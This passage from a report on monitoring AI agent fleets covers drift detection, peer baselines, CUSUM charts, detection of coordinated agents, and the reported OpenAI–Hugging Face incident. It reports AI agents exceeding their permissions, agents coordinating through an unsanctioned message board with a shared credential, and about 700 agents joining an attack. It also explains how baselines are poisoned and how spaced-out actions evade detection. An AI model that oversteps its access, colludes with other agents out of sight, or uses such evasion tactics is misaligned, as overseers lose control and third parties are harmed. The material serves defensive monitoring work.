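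That result is weak evidence about real companies, partly because it comes from only four cases. More fundamentally, the people who wrote the simulation chose how much each employee varies and how much employees differ from each other. Those choices fix the index of individuality and therefore largely determine which comparison works best.

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) used better data: two months of records from about 5,500 people at a real company. An independent team had added invented attacks, based on known cases, to the records of a few users. The researchers ranked every user-day (one person's activity on one day) by how abnormal it was. The table shows how many of the altered user-days ranked near the top when the researchers used the same family of detectors with different comparisons.

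| Month and comparison | AUC | Found in the top 500 | Found in the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September, user's own days | 0.970 | 3 of 98 | 72 of 98 |
| September, all users on the same day | 0.863 | 20 of 98 | 57 of 98 |
| September, raw counts | 0.879 | 10 of 98 | 56 of 98 |
| October, user's own days | 0.979 | 5 of 44 | 37 of 44 |
| October, user's group on the same day | 0.914 | 1 of 44 | 29 of 44 |
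| October, raw counts | 0.909 | 0 of 44 | 20 of 44 |

Senator and colleagues concluded that ranking each day among the same user's other days gave the best results. For September, that is true only if analysts can review thousands of cases. A team with time for 500 would have found 20 of the altered days by comparing users with one another on the same day, but only 3 by comparing each user with their own history. AUC doesn't show this difference because it averages over the whole ranking, and analysts review only the top. Even the best list of 5,000 contained about 70 ordinary days for every altered one, because the attacks were so rare.

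The test probably also overstates how well own-history comparison works. The researchers ranked each day against the user's whole month, including later days, which a live monitor could not do. The attacks also added to the user's ordinary activity on only a limited number of days, so they were likely to stand out from the user's other days.

### A draft standard for agents

Sharif, who proposed the signed peer-group lists, also specifies how to combine comparisons for AI agents. The August 2026 version of the proposal would require every monitor to keep a short-term baseline (the recommended window is 24 hours) and a long-term one (90 days), and to score behaviour against both. The longer baseline is mainly meant to expose an attacker who gradually shifts the shorter one.

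Each action gets a score from 0 to 1, which combines how fast the agent is acting, its mix of activities, its choice of tool and how well the action fits the agent's peer group. The draft lets whoever builds the monitor choose the weights, but they must disclose them to anyone who receives its alerts. Two products could therefore both follow the draft and score the same agent's actions differently. If the four parts had equal weights, an action that was as abnormal as possible for the peer group but otherwise normal would score only 0.25.

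The top of the scale is the largest deviation during the baseline period. An agent that had one chaotic day in that period would need an even more chaotic day to reach 1, and a deviation ten times the baseline maximum would still score 1. The 24-hour window also suits some agents better than others. By the weighted estimate, one day of data is nearly enough to learn the usual level of an agent in the original fleet, but gives almost no information about a research agent's usual level.

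Sharif's worked example is a shopping agent that normally makes payments of around $40. An attacker's hidden instruction makes it repeatedly try to send $5,000 to a new recipient within 30 seconds. The agent's speed, activities, payment method and recipient all change at once, so almost any set of weights would trigger an alert. The draft doesn't calculate a score for the example or report any error rates.

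The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Sharif, its only author, works at a company called CyberSecAI and submitted it as an individual. The draft is not a standard, and it will expire in February 2027 unless Sharif renews it.

### Averaging the scores or alerting on either

The weighted estimate combines two expected levels and then calculates one score, which gives a different result from averaging two finished scores. After 30 days of history, Agent A's jump to 12 scores 5.9 with the weighted estimate. Averaging its own-history score of 6.0 and its fleet score of 0.5 gives only 3.25, because half the weight goes to the fleet comparison, where the jump barely stands out.

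Averaging still helps when a problem shows up moderately in both comparisons. Suppose the two scores vary independently in healthy agents, and an operator sets each rule's alert level to give 1.35 false alarms a day among 1,000 agents. The table shows how many problems each rule would miss on a given day.

| Rule | Alert level | Missed if one score rises by 3 | Missed if both scores rise by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
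| Average of the two scores | 2.1 | 81% | 11% |
| Either score | 3.2 | 58% | 34% |
| Both scores | 1.8 | 97% | 21% |

Alerting when either score is high works better for problems that only one comparison can reveal, such as an agent that has misbehaved since its first day. To keep false alarms from doubling, the alert level has to rise from 3 to 3.2. Ten measures with two comparisons each give 20 chances of a false alarm, so the level has to rise to about 3.8.

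Requiring both scores to be high is useful mainly when the whole fleet gets busy. The end-of-quarter rush raises every own-history score in the original fleet by 5 but leaves the same-day fleet scores unchanged. Alerting on either score would then flag about 960 of the 1,000 agents, and averaging the two would flag about 700. Requiring both would flag only about 37, but it would flag just as few if a faulty instruction had caused the increase.

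These differences shrink when the two scores rise and fall together. The correlation between an agent's own-history score and its fleet score is only 0.24 in the original fleet. In the research fleet it is 0.97, so a second score adds almost nothing and the operator can skip it.

When the scores differ, averaging them can hide a strong warning. Senator and colleagues ranked users with four detection methods, and one of the six people with added attacks came 2,926th by one method and 30th by another, an average of 1,478. An analyst who took the top 50 from each list would have reviewed that person, so the separate scores are worth keeping even if an average decides the order of the queue.

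## Catching slow drift

All of these rules score one day at a time, so they can miss slow drift, in which no single day looks unusual. The operator's chance of noticing drift depends mostly on how old the reference is and whether the monitor adds up small differences across days.

### A rise of 0.05 a day

Suppose Agent A usually makes 6 outbound writes per 100 tasks, and that average starts to rise by 0.05 a day, a twentieth of the agent's normal daily variation. The average reaches 9 after 60 days and about 24 after a year. The table shows when it would reach each alert level, ignoring random variation.

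| Comparison | Alert level | Day on which Agent A reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Own history, rolling 30-day reference | 3 above the average of the previous 30 days | Never |
| Own history, frozen reference | 9 | 60 |
| Peers in the same role, averaging 6 with a standard deviation of 1.2 | 9.6 | 72 |
| Whole fleet | 22.4 | About 327 |
| Fixed ceiling | 30 | 480 |

The rolling reference rises with the agent's readings, as in the faster rise described earlier. The previous 30 days are on average 15.5 days old, so the readings stay about 0.8 standard deviations (15.5 × 0.05) above the reference, however long the rise continues. Random variation will push a reading over the limit every few months, but the operator would probably dismiss an isolated alert as a false alarm.

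Random variation also makes the other alerts fire earlier, because a single high day is enough to trigger one. The frozen reference has a 50% chance of triggering an alert by day 31, and the fleet threshold has the same chance by about day 298. The delay matters because the extra writes add up. At 600 tasks a day, Agent A would have made about 550 extra writes by day 60 and about 16,000 by day 327.

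### Adding up small differences

A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of an agent's departures from a frozen baseline. Factories have long used such charts, and Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes gradual shifts as their main use. Each day, the monitor converts the agent's reading to a z-score and subtracts a fixed *allowance*, usually 0.5. It adds the result to the previous day's total and replaces any negative total with zero. It raises an alert when the total passes a limit, usually 5. The statistics software company JMP gives the formula for increases as:

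today's sum = max(0, yesterday's sum + z − allowance)

While an agent behaves normally, its z-score averages zero, so the allowance pulls the total back down. Once the agent runs more than half a standard deviation above its baseline, the total tends to grow. Agent A's total starts growing after day 10, again assuming no random variation.

| Day | Average level | z-score | z-score minus allowance | Sum |
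|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 14 | 6.7 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.80 |
| 22 | 7.1 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 3.90 |
| 23 | 7.15 | 1.15 | 0.65 | 4.55 |
| 24 | 7.2 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 5.25 |

The chart signals on day 24, after about 90 extra writes, when the agent is only 1.2 standard deviations above its usual level. In practice, random variation would move the alert several days earlier or later. The last day on which the sum was zero gives a rough starting date for the investigation. Here that is day 10, ten days after the drift began.

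The allowance determines which changes the chart finds fastest. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting it to half the shift that the operator wants to catch. For a sudden shift of that size, no other chart with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter average delay. The usual allowance of 0.5 is therefore best for sudden shifts of one standard deviation. If Agent A rose a tenth as fast, by 0.005 a day, the chart would not raise an alarm until day 145. Lowering the allowance to 0.25 would bring the alarm forward to day 108, with the limit raised to about 8.5 to keep false alarms equally rare.

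### False alarms from a CUSUM

With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, a pair of CUSUM charts that tracks both increases and decreases gives a false alarm about every 465 days. Across 1,000 agents, that is about two a day, or one a day if the operator tracks only increases. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from another statistics software company, gives 370 days between false alarms for a plain limit of three standard deviations in either direction. The CUSUM therefore raises slightly fewer false alarms. It also catches small changes much faster, taking about 10 days on average to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, compared with about 44 for the plain limit.

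After an alert, the operator has to restart the sum. Restarting it at 2.5 instead of zero helps if the operator isn't sure the problem is fixed. SigmaXL calculates that the chart then catches a remaining shift of one standard deviation in about 6 days and gives a false alarm every 430 days.

These figures assume the operator knows the agent's true usual level. An average of 30 days is typically off by 1 ÷ √30, or 0.18 standard deviations. If it is too low by that much, the chart adds an extra 0.18 to the sum every day, and false alarms for an increase come about every 225 days instead of every 930. A frozen baseline for a CUSUM therefore needs a longer learning period, perhaps 90 days, than one for single readings.

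A single busy day can also distort the sum. When the end of a quarter adds 5 writes per 100 tasks, Agent A's sum rises by 4.5, almost enough for an alert, and the increase takes about nine days to disappear. The operator can correct the count for expected seasonal peaks or cap each day's z-score at 2 or 3. The cap makes the sum slower to react to large jumps, but a separate limit on single readings can catch those.

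### Exponentially weighted averages

An *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) smooths out daily noise instead of adding up differences. It gives the most weight to today's reading and steadily less to older ones:

today's average = 0.1 × today's z-score + 0.9 × yesterday's average

With a weight of 0.1, about two thirds of the average comes from the last ten days. Smoothing reduces the average's standard deviation to √(0.1 ÷ 1.9), or 0.23, so a small rise stands out more clearly than in a single reading. An alert threshold of 0.64, which is 2.8 of these standard deviations, gives about as many false alarms as the CUSUM. Without random variation, Agent A's average reaches the threshold on day 21.

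The three-day difference between the EWMA and the CUSUM is too small to matter. The EWMA may be easier to explain to colleagues because it estimates the agent's current level. Using either method instead of single readings matters much more than which of the two is used.

The reference that the monitor subtracts from each reading before smoothing or adding matters more. An EWMA used as the baseline is another rolling reference, and Agent A would never be more than half a standard deviation above it. A CUSUM of z-scores from the 30-day rolling reference does better and would signal around day 37. But if the agent's rate rose by less than 0.032 writes per 100 tasks each day, its z-scores would stay below the allowance and the total would never build up. At 0.03 a day, Agent A would add 11 writes per 100 tasks in a year without an alert, while a CUSUM with a frozen reference would signal on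 day 35.

### When the whole fleet drifts

Now suppose that all 1,000 agents rise by 0.05 a day, perhaps because a shared document they consult keeps growing. After 100 days the fleet average has risen from 10 to 15, as in the end-of-quarter rush. A same-day threshold has risen with it, so the number of alerts hasn't changed. Comparing agents with their peer groups also misses the drift, because each agent stays as close to its peers as before.

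A frozen reference does detect the rise. With a frozen fleet threshold, about 37 agents would raise alerts on day 100, as in the rush. CUSUMs based on each agent's frozen history would react much earlier, and hundreds would signal within the same few weeks. So many alerts at once point to a shared cause, which the operator should investigate as one problem.

Adding one chart for the fleet's average takes less work. Averaging over 1,000 agents removes nearly all of their individual variation, leaving mostly shared changes in workload. If these changes move the fleet average by about 0.5 on a typical day, a CUSUM of that average would signal on day 15. Keeping the same chart for each role would detect drift that affects only one role, such as the refund agents.

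A fixed limit also catches slow drift eventually. If the limit is 30 writes per 100 tasks, Agent B, which starts at 22, would reach it after 160 days, and an average agent would reach it after 400. A ban on a specific action works faster because the first violation triggers it.

### Telling drift from legitimate change

A CUSUM with a frozen reference signals whether the drift is harmful or the agent's job has grown. If Agent A gradually took on customers who need more emails, its CUSUM would also signal on day 24. It would then signal again on the first day after each restart, because an agent that has settled at 12 scores 6 against the old baseline, which is enough to pass the limit in one day.

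The operator can first check whether a change in the task mix explains the rise. If it doesn't, someone has to look at the traces and decide whether to approve a new baseline. Planned model updates need a separate procedure because they can change many agents' behaviour overnight.

Comparing a short window with a long one reduces the number of such reviews. The operator might subtract each agent's 90-day average from its 7-day average. When behaviour is stable, the difference stays near zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.36 for Agent A, so an alert set at three standard deviations triggers at 1.1. During the rise of 0.05 a day, the difference passes 1.1 on about day 30 and levels off at 2.1 if the rise continues. If the rise ends after 60 days, the long average catches up, and the alerts stop about four weeks later. Sharif would trigger an alert whenever the draft standard's short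 and long baselines diverge significantly, on that basis alone.

However, the alerts stop whether or not anyone has explained the change. And if Agent A's writes per 100 tasks rose by only 0.025 a day, the difference would never reach 1.1, even though the agent would be making 9 more writes per 100 tasks after a year. The operator should keep the original frozen baseline even after approving a newer one, and compare the agent with both every few months. Otherwise, the operator could approve a series of small changes that add up to one nobody would have approved all at once.

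### Poisoning a baseline

Some drift may be deliberate. In *baseline poisoning*, someone who can influence an agent's behaviour changes it slowly, so that the monitor learns to treat the new behaviour as normal and later misses an attack.

How easily this works depends on how the monitor forgets. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that averages past data and flags anything further from that average than a set distance. They assumed the worst case, an attacker who knows the detector's current state and can add data just inside the limit every time. If the detector keeps a fixed number of readings, the average moves in direct proportion to the amount of poisoned data. If it keeps everything, each new reading counts for less than the one before, and the effort grows exponentially:

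poisoned readings needed, fixed window = window size × distance moved

poisoned readings needed, growing history ≥ initial readings × (e^distance moved − 1)

Here the distance is a multiple of the alert distance, which is 3 writes per 100 tasks for Agent A. The table applies the formulas to daily readings, starting with 30 clean days.

| Level the monitor treats as normal moves from 6 to | Days needed, fixed 30-day window | Days needed, growing history |
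|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30 | 52 |
| 12 | 60 | 192 |
| 15 | 90 | 573 |
| 18 | 120 | 1,608 |

Kloft and Laskov also tried more careful rules for choosing which old reading to discard, such as the one most similar to the new reading. The poisoning still progressed linearly. A larger window slows the poisoning, but a growing history barely adapts to legitimate change. After a year of readings at 6, a month at a new and approved level of 10 would raise Agent A's average only to 6.3. A frozen reference is safer than either against poisoning because later data can't move it, but it is still vulnerable if the attacker was active during the learning period.

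Tests on network traffic suggest that patient attackers can succeed in practice. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) used data from Abilene, an American research network. Their detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the normal variation in traffic. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks that flood the network with traffic. One week of poisoned training data could raise the miss rate to 24%, and three weeks of slowly increasing poisoning raised it to 50%.

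The same group found in *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) that the gradual version takes only moderately longer and needs much less added traffic. That makes it harder to notice as it happens. In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues developed a defence that uses robust statistics, which, like the median, limit the influence of extreme readings. Using a median for an agent's baseline would help against a few extreme days, but not against a month in which every day is slightly too high.

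### Peers as an independent reference

An attacker who controls Agent A can move A's baseline, but not the baselines of agents outside the attacker's control. If the other agents in A's role haven't changed, A will cross their limit of 9.6 however far its own baseline has moved.

Kloft and Laskov's analysis shows why a pooled baseline is harder to poison. When the attacker supplies only a fraction of the data, legitimate readings keep pulling the average back, and the expected shift can't exceed this ceiling:

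maximum shift = attacker's share ÷ (1 − attacker's share)

An attacker who controls 4 of the 40 agents in a role (10%) can move the group's average by at most 0.11 of the alert distance, or about 0.4 writes per 100 tasks. With half of the agents, the attacker can move it by the full alert distance. Comparing an agent with its own history offers no such protection, because whoever controls the agent may control all of its readings.

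The protection depends on the peers being independent. Agents in the same role often share a model, instructions and reference documents, so one manipulated document could affect all 40. The attacker's share is then effectively 100%, as in fleet-wide drift. False members can also shift a group's norm, as described earlier. Comparison with peers should therefore supplement a frozen baseline, not replace it.

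### Evidence on drift in AI agents

There is little evidence on how fast AI agents drift. Researchers use "drift" for several kinds of change, and none of the four 2026 studies below followed deployed agents over weeks or months of ordinary work.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) comes closest to studying the gradual change that a CUSUM detects, but its results come from 847 simulated workflows in office automation, financial analysis and compliance. Rath used the first 20 interactions of each workflow as a fixed baseline and calculated a stability index over rolling windows of 50 interactions. The index combined 12 measures, including the agents' choice of tools, the order of their calls and how often humans had to step in. It fell below 0.85, where 1 is perfect stability, after a median of 73 interactions (interquartile range 52 to 114).

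The figure of 73 interactions depends on the assumptions of a simulation that imitated models as old as GPT-4, so it is not a reliable forecast. It may also partly reflect the measurement method. A quarter of the workflows crossed the threshold by interaction 52, just after the first full window, and a baseline of only 20 interactions is noisy. The study's list of measures is more useful, because an operator could apply them to real traces.

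*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) studies drift within long, real sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, where the agent forgets a user's instructions or repeats a mistake the user has already pointed out. Wang's tool compares each user prompt with a fixed set of sentences that describe good and bad ways of working. It reached an AUC of 0.83 against labels from a separate language model. Because the tool scores the user's prompts and not the agent's actions, it gives only indirect evidence of what the agent did.

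Wang found that the fixed sentences become outdated, and chose a more cautious remedy than a rolling reference. Users mark alerts as right or wrong, and the tool uses their answers to propose new weights and sentences. It accepts the changes automatically only if they improve its score on a set of test prompts. Operators could check baselines the same way, by testing whether a proposed baseline still catches a stored set of known problems.

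*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies drift in which a false or malicious memory changes what an agent does. Such drift can begin with a single retrieved memory, so there may be no gradual trend to detect. The researchers compared two runs of the same agent. They saved its state just before an action and let it finish the task, then restored that state, rewrote one memory to remove the suspicious part, and let it finish again. They recorded whether the next action changed, whether an attack or a policy violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded. They repeated each pair of runs three times and took the majority result.

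Replaying every task this way would be too slow for live use, so Pan and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the replay results from what is known before the agent acts. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, this detector caught 73% of the harmful memories in one benchmark and 55% in a harder one, while wrongly flagging 10% of the harmless ones. The best general-purpose model they tried, Claude Opus 5, caught 56% and 40%. Only about 4% of the memories in the harder benchmark were harmful, so only about one in five of the detector's flags there was correct. False flags matter less here than they would in alerts to a human analyst, because the system responds to a flag by rewriting the memory.

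As a live defence, DriftGuard cut the attack success rate from 20–77% to 3–6% across three types of attack and three benchmarks, and added about 1.5 seconds per task. But Pan and colleagues changed only one memory at a time, so the method can miss memories that are harmless alone but harmful together. They also warn that the rewriting may not be safe against attacks unlike those they tested.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exceed their permissions within one session when nobody is attacking them. In one example, an agent that has to draft a follow-up email searches a manager's mailbox for extra context. The study evaluated 25,207 runs by 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of its tasks but overstepped in 57% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick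 overstepped in 3% of runs but completed only 27% of its tasks. The shortcuts were rarely necessary, since at least one model finished 86% of the tasks without overstepping.

The tasks were designed to tempt agents to overstep, so these rates don't measure how often agents do so in ordinary work. But the overstepping was consistent, so a baseline drawn from an agent's own history would miss it. Each model's rate varied by less than two percentage points between repeated rounds, and on tasks where the three most prone models overstepped at least once, they did so in about 85% of attempts. An agent that collects too much data on its first day will probably collect too much on its hundredth, so a CUSUM would stay near zero. Comparing the agent with its fleet may not reveal the problem either if its peers run the same model. The operator needs a fixed limit on which data each task may use, and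 the gateway should enforce it from the first call because the excess collection tended to happen in the first half of a run.

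## Catching coordinated deviation

When agents act together, each one can change by no more than it drifts in a day, even though their combined change is large and sudden.

### Pooling own-history scores

Suppose that one day, 200 of the 1,000 agents in the invented fleet each make one more outbound write per 100 tasks than usual, a rise of one within-agent standard deviation. If each agent has its own alarm set at three standard deviations, the operator can expect about 5.6 alerts, compared with 1.35 on an ordinary day. About one of those alerts will come from an unchanged agent, and about 195 of the 200 changed agents will raise no alert.

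The operator can instead *pool* the evidence by averaging all 1,000 own-history z-scores. On an ordinary day this average is close to zero. Its standard error, the typical amount chance moves it, is 1 ÷ √1,000, or 0.032. The 200 agents raise the average by 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2, or 6.3 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

Scoring each agent against its own history before averaging matters when the fleet's membership changes. Suppose the company starts 1,000 new agents every day, so none has a history. The average of their raw readings varies partly because each day's agents have different usual levels. The standard deviation of a reading is 4.12 instead of 1, the standard error of the average is 0.13, and the same rise of 0.2 is only 1.5 standard errors. In a fleet whose membership never changes, the raw average would work about as well as the pooled score, but most companies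 add and remove agents constantly.

Pooling scores across the whole fleet can still miss a small group. In the earlier example, the 40 agents that split a forbidden upload raise the fleet's average score by 0.04, or 1.3 standard errors. But if those 40 agents make up one role, the role's average rises by 1, which is 6.3 standard errors for a group of that size. The operator should therefore keep a pooled score for the fleet, for each role, and for each set of agents that share a tool or a folder.

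### Removing shared causes first

These calculations assume that healthy agents vary independently of one another. In practice a busy morning affects many agents at once, and so does a quirk of the model they share. If every pair of agents has the same correlation, the standard error of the average is:

standard error = √((1 + (n − 1) × correlation) ÷ n)

| Correlation between agents | Standard error of the fleet's average score | Size of the 0.2 rise, in standard errors |
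|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 6.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.318 | 0.6 |

An operator would need more than a century of daily readings to detect a correlation of 0.01 between two agents. Yet that correlation makes the pooled score of 1,000 agents only as precise as that of 91 independent ones, and a larger fleet barely helps. If a fifth of the agents in a fleet of a million rose by one standard deviation, the pooled score would still rise by only 2 standard errors. The easiest way to check a fleet for this problem is to measure how much its pooled score varies on ordinary days. For 1,000 agents, a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.03 means that their scores are correlated.

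The operator should therefore remove common causes before pooling, by correcting each agent's expected count for workload, task mix and the calendar. Subtracting the fleet's average for the day would be a mistake, because that average includes the deviation the operator is looking for.

A comparison group works better, because the effect of a busy day cancels out if it is the same in both groups. Suppose only 500 of the agents can write to a shared folder, and all 200 deviating agents are among them. The average score of those 500 rises by 0.4, while the average of the other 500 stays the same. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(1 ÷ 500 + 1 ÷ 500) = 0.063, so the rise is again 6.3 standard errors. It is hard, though, to find a comparison group that does the same kind of work but could not have taken part in the deviation.

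### A few deviations among many agents

An average is most useful when many agents deviate slightly. If only 40 of the 1,000 agents deviate, each by two standard deviations, the fleet's average moves by 2.5 standard errors. A shift that large would happen by chance about twice a year.

The operator can also count the agents above some cut-off and compare that count with the number expected by chance. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace this idea to a story the statistician John Tukey told in class. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud to find 11 significant at the 5% level, but a senior colleague points out that 12.5 would be expected by chance alone. Tukey called this second look at a whole body of tests the *higher criticism*.

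The table gives scores at three cut-offs for the fleet, whose agents vary independently. Each score is the observed count minus the expected count, divided by the count's standard deviation.

| Cut-off (own-history z-score) | Agents above it on a normal day | 200 agents up by 1: agents above it | Score | 40 agents up by 2: agents above it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 227 | 5.9 | 186 | 2.4 |
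| 2 | 23 | 50 | 5.8 | 42 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 7.6 | 5.4 |

A low cut-off is best for many small deviations and a high one for a few larger ones, but the operator doesn't know in advance which to expect. Donoho and Jin's solution is to try every cut-off and keep the highest score. The monitor converts each agent's z-score to a p-value, the chance that a normal agent would score at least as high. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and calculates:

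higher criticism = the largest value of √n × (i ÷ n − pᵢ) ÷ √(pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ))

Here pᵢ is the i-th smallest p-value, and i runs over a chosen share of the agents, such as the half with the smallest p-values. The method takes the highest of many scores, and this maximum will often exceed 2 on a normal day, so the alert level has to be based on its values on normal days.

Donoho and Jin proved that in very large samples this method succeeds wherever the best possible test would, although that test has to know beforehand how many cases deviate and by how much. They also showed where simpler methods fall short. If the number of deviating agents is below the square root of the total, they are too few to move the average noticeably. If each deviation is also smaller than the largest chance reading, looking for the single highest score can fail too. In a fleet of 1,000, higher criticism has an advantage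 over the single highest score when roughly 6 to 32 agents deviate. For that range, the theory gives the smallest rise that any method can detect:

deviating agents = n^(1 − β)

smallest detectable rise = √(2 × (β − ½) × ln n)

For 16 agents out of 1,000, β is 0.6 and the formula gives a rise of 1.2 standard deviations, which is too optimistic for a fleet of that size. If 16 agents each rise by 1.2, only about 3 more than the usual 23 exceed a cut-off of 2, and nobody would notice. The formula describes what happens as the number of agents grows without limit, so an operator should simulate its own fleet instead of relying on the formula.

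Higher criticism is also sensitive to shared causes. With a correlation of 0.01, a typical shared swing lifts about 25 extra agents over a cut-off of 1, which gives a score of 2.2 even when nothing is wrong. Statisticians have since developed versions for correlated data, and a later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), cites some of them.

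A high score doesn't show which agents are responsible either. When 40 agents rise by two standard deviations, 42 agents exceed a cut-off of 2, but only about 20 of them are among those 40. The other 22 are healthy agents that happened to be busy that day.

### Looking for agents that act in step

Agents that follow a shared plan often have to use the same things at about the same time. An operator can look for this overlap even when every agent's counts are normal. The best-documented example comes from social networks. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which Facebook used to find fake and hijacked accounts. In one example, 450 accounts uploaded photos promoting diet pills from a handful of internet addresses, in bursts that were obvious on a chart, while the uploads of 450 ordinary accounts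 were scattered across the week.

The SynchroTrap paper suggests that attackers act in sync for economic reasons. Attackers control many accounts from a limited number of machines, and their customers set deadlines, such as gaining a certain number of followers within a given number of days.

SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and an object, such as the page that the account liked or the address it connected from. Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set window, for example an hour. The system then measures how similar two accounts are:

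similarity = matched actions ÷ (first account's actions + second account's actions − matched actions)

Suppose two AI agents, J and K, each upload 10 files in a week, and 8 of J's uploads match K's. Their similarity is 8 ÷ (10 + 10 − 8) = 0.67. With only one match it would be 1 ÷ 19, or 0.05. SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold, groups connected accounts into clusters, and treats large clusters as suspicious. If K is linked to both J and a third agent, L, all three form a cluster even if J and L have nothing in common.

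The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the fleet's size, so a fleet of 1,000 agents has 499,500 pairs. Facebook had over 600 million daily users, so SynchroTrap compares only accounts that acted on the same object, counts their matches daily, and adds up the counts at the end of the week.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples of these accounts and confirmed that at least 99% were malicious in each of the five services SynchroTrap covered. That is excellent precision, but the samples contained only accounts that SynchroTrap had caught, so they don't show how many campaigns it missed. Facebook kept its thresholds secret, so other operators have to find their own.

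Those thresholds would be harder to choose for AI agents. People use a social network at scattered times, but a scheduler may start 300 refund agents at nine o'clock and have them all open the same policy document. SynchroTrap would put them in one cluster. An operator could ignore objects that most of the fleet uses and concentrate on rare ones. If six agents with no common task all write to an otherwise unused folder, that deserves an investigation even if each does it only once.

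Rare objects also reveal contacts between agents that exchange no direct messages. AWS recommends mapping which agents communicate and checking the map against the documented boundaries between them. To include indirect contacts, the operator would have to add a link to the map whenever one agent reads something another has written.

Attackers can avoid detection by spacing out their actions. Cao and colleagues proved an upper limit on how many accounts can act on one object without detection, but with hourly windows over a week that limit is about 10⁴⁹ accounts, far too high to be reassuring. In practice, SynchroTrap's protection comes from the time and money attackers lose by spacing out their actions, and an AI agent may have little of either at stake. The system can also miss a short, intense burst, which a comparison with each agent's own history would probably catch.

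### Telling coordination from a common cause

Agents can behave alike without coordinating. They may have received the same faulty instruction or may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
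|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The models had answered separately, so none of this agreement came from coordination. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. The errors of more accurate models were also more alike, even when the models came from different companies. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

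More recent models show the same tendency. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, some of which have one tempting wrong answer, so agents may agree less often when they choose among many possible actions. Even so, errors in a fleet that uses models from several suppliers are probably less independent than they seem, so an operator can't assume that an action is acceptable just because agents built on different models all chose it.

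Timing can help distinguish coordination from a faulty instruction. A faulty instruction affects every agent that receives it, whether or not they have been in contact. Coordination spreads between agents, so an agent's behaviour should change only after it has read something from another. The agents' actions can also help, because a common cause tends to make agents do the same thing, while a shared plan may divide the work so that one agent finds a password and another uses it.

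A better test is to run copies of the agents on the same tasks without any shared storage or messages. If the copies still deviate, the deviation has a common cause. If they stop deviating, the agents probably needed contact with each other to deviate. The test takes a lot of compute for long tasks, and agents may behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested.

Even proven coordination may be harmless, because companies deploy groups of agents so that they will cooperate. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) call this the boundary problem in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages. In a simulation the paper cites, pricing programs learned to keep prices high just by responding to each other's prices. Regulators of human markets deal with such uncertainty by screening bids and prices for suspicious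 patterns, then auditing the cases that stand out. An operator could likewise treat clusters of agents as a reason to read the traces, not as proof of a plan.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents described earlier, which left one another messages in a shared software repository, were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. They were among tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched and meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that the 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

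The behaviour began months earlier. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first message to May 12, during training, when an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking whether another agent had it. Other agents soon found such notes and wrote their own. They ran this message board using a shared credential that OpenAI had given them for downloading software. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among the signals the company failed to act on.

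Three later alerts reached OpenAI's responders.

| Date | What triggered the alert | What responders found | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A scan of network ports inside the research environment | ExploitGym agents were using the repository as a message board and as a route through the network | The test could continue |
| July 5 | The repository had failed after days of heavy use by agents | Agents had gained administrator-level control of it | They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
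| July 19 | Unusual identity-related calls from accounts linked to the repository | The calls came from ExploitGym runs | They stopped the runs and began to disable the test |

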